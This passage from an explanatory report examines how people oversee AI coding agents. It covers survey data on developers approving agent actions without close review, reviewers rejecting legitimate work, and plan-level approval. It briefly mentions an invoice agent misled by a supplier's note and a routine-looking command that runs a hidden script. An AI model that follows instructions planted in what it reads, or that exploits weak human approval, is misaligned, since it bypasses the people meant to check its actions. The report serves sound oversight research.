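People can also reject what they should approve. The volunteers with the organized evidence refused 14% of the legitimate requests. Sterz and colleagues describe research in which people trusted a system too little, or themselves too much, and overrode correct outputs. A team therefore can't judge its reviewers by how often they say no.

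Outside experiments, many people often approve requests without looking at them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and changing the settings of a live system. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

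Many developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully did not take the same care when approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review. Approval requests may therefore get the least attention from the people whose agents have the most freedom.

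Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues took into account how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard of and how many requests they approved. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical harm also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

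These are people's own accounts, and the sample doesn't represent all developers. A quick approval can also be sensible if the action is harmless, but a person often can't tell that from the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script, so approving the command means approving whatever the script contains.

Giving people something concrete to inspect may help. Developers who read diffs, which show which lines of code have changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which seeing the details of an action and its history made people more accurate.

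Supervision also takes effort that doesn't show up in response times. In the survey, 83% of developers agreed that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half reported both. The savings may also be smaller than developers think. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although they had taken 19% longer. That study used earlier tools, so the figure may be out of date, but it is a reason to measure the time instead of asking people about it.

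### When a person's answer is worth having

People have a clear advantage over agents when a decision depends on what people want. In the survey, 65% of developers had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked for. Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky command. An agent can't look up an intention that nobody has written down, so even a more capable agent may still need to ask.

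Limiting a person's options can also help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a program proposes a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the set includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the program uses it without asking. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people and the program together were more accurate when the person could choose only from this set. This supports asking short questions like those from 2004, such as whether to continue, suspend or cancel a plan, provided that the options include a good one.

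Teams can also use people's time better by asking them to approve whole plans instead of single steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes the coding agent Devin, which asks for approval once when it has a plan and again when it has finished the code. If a plan has 40 steps and each request takes 33 seconds, approving every step takes 22 minutes. Two careful five-minute reviews take 10 minutes, and the person can see how the steps fit together. But the invoice agent's original plan would have looked fine, because the agent went wrong only after reading the supplier's note. Approving a plan in advance works only if something then checks that the agents follow it.

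Human input did harm when the team had to wait for an overloaded person, as with the ten fire engines, and when a person without the relevant facts refused legitimate work. It may also do harm when people step in where the machines are managing well. One of the assembly operators took slightly longer with shared initiative than with help on request. Sellner and colleagues suspect that the operator took over tasks the robots would have done faster, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The OFFSET commanders mostly avoided this problem by choosing tactics for whole groups and leaving the details to the software.

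None of these studies tested real people making coordination decisions for a large team of language-model agents. A developer could run such an experiment by saving the team's state when it raises a question, then continuing from there twice, once with a person's answer and once with the agents' own. If the agents' decisions led to success 60% of the time and people's decisions 70%, about 350 decisions of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. At 20 decisions a run, as in the simulation with 80 aircraft, the experiment would need fewer than 20 runs with people answering. It would have to count the time spent waiting for each answer against the person, because delay was the main way people made the fire teams worse.
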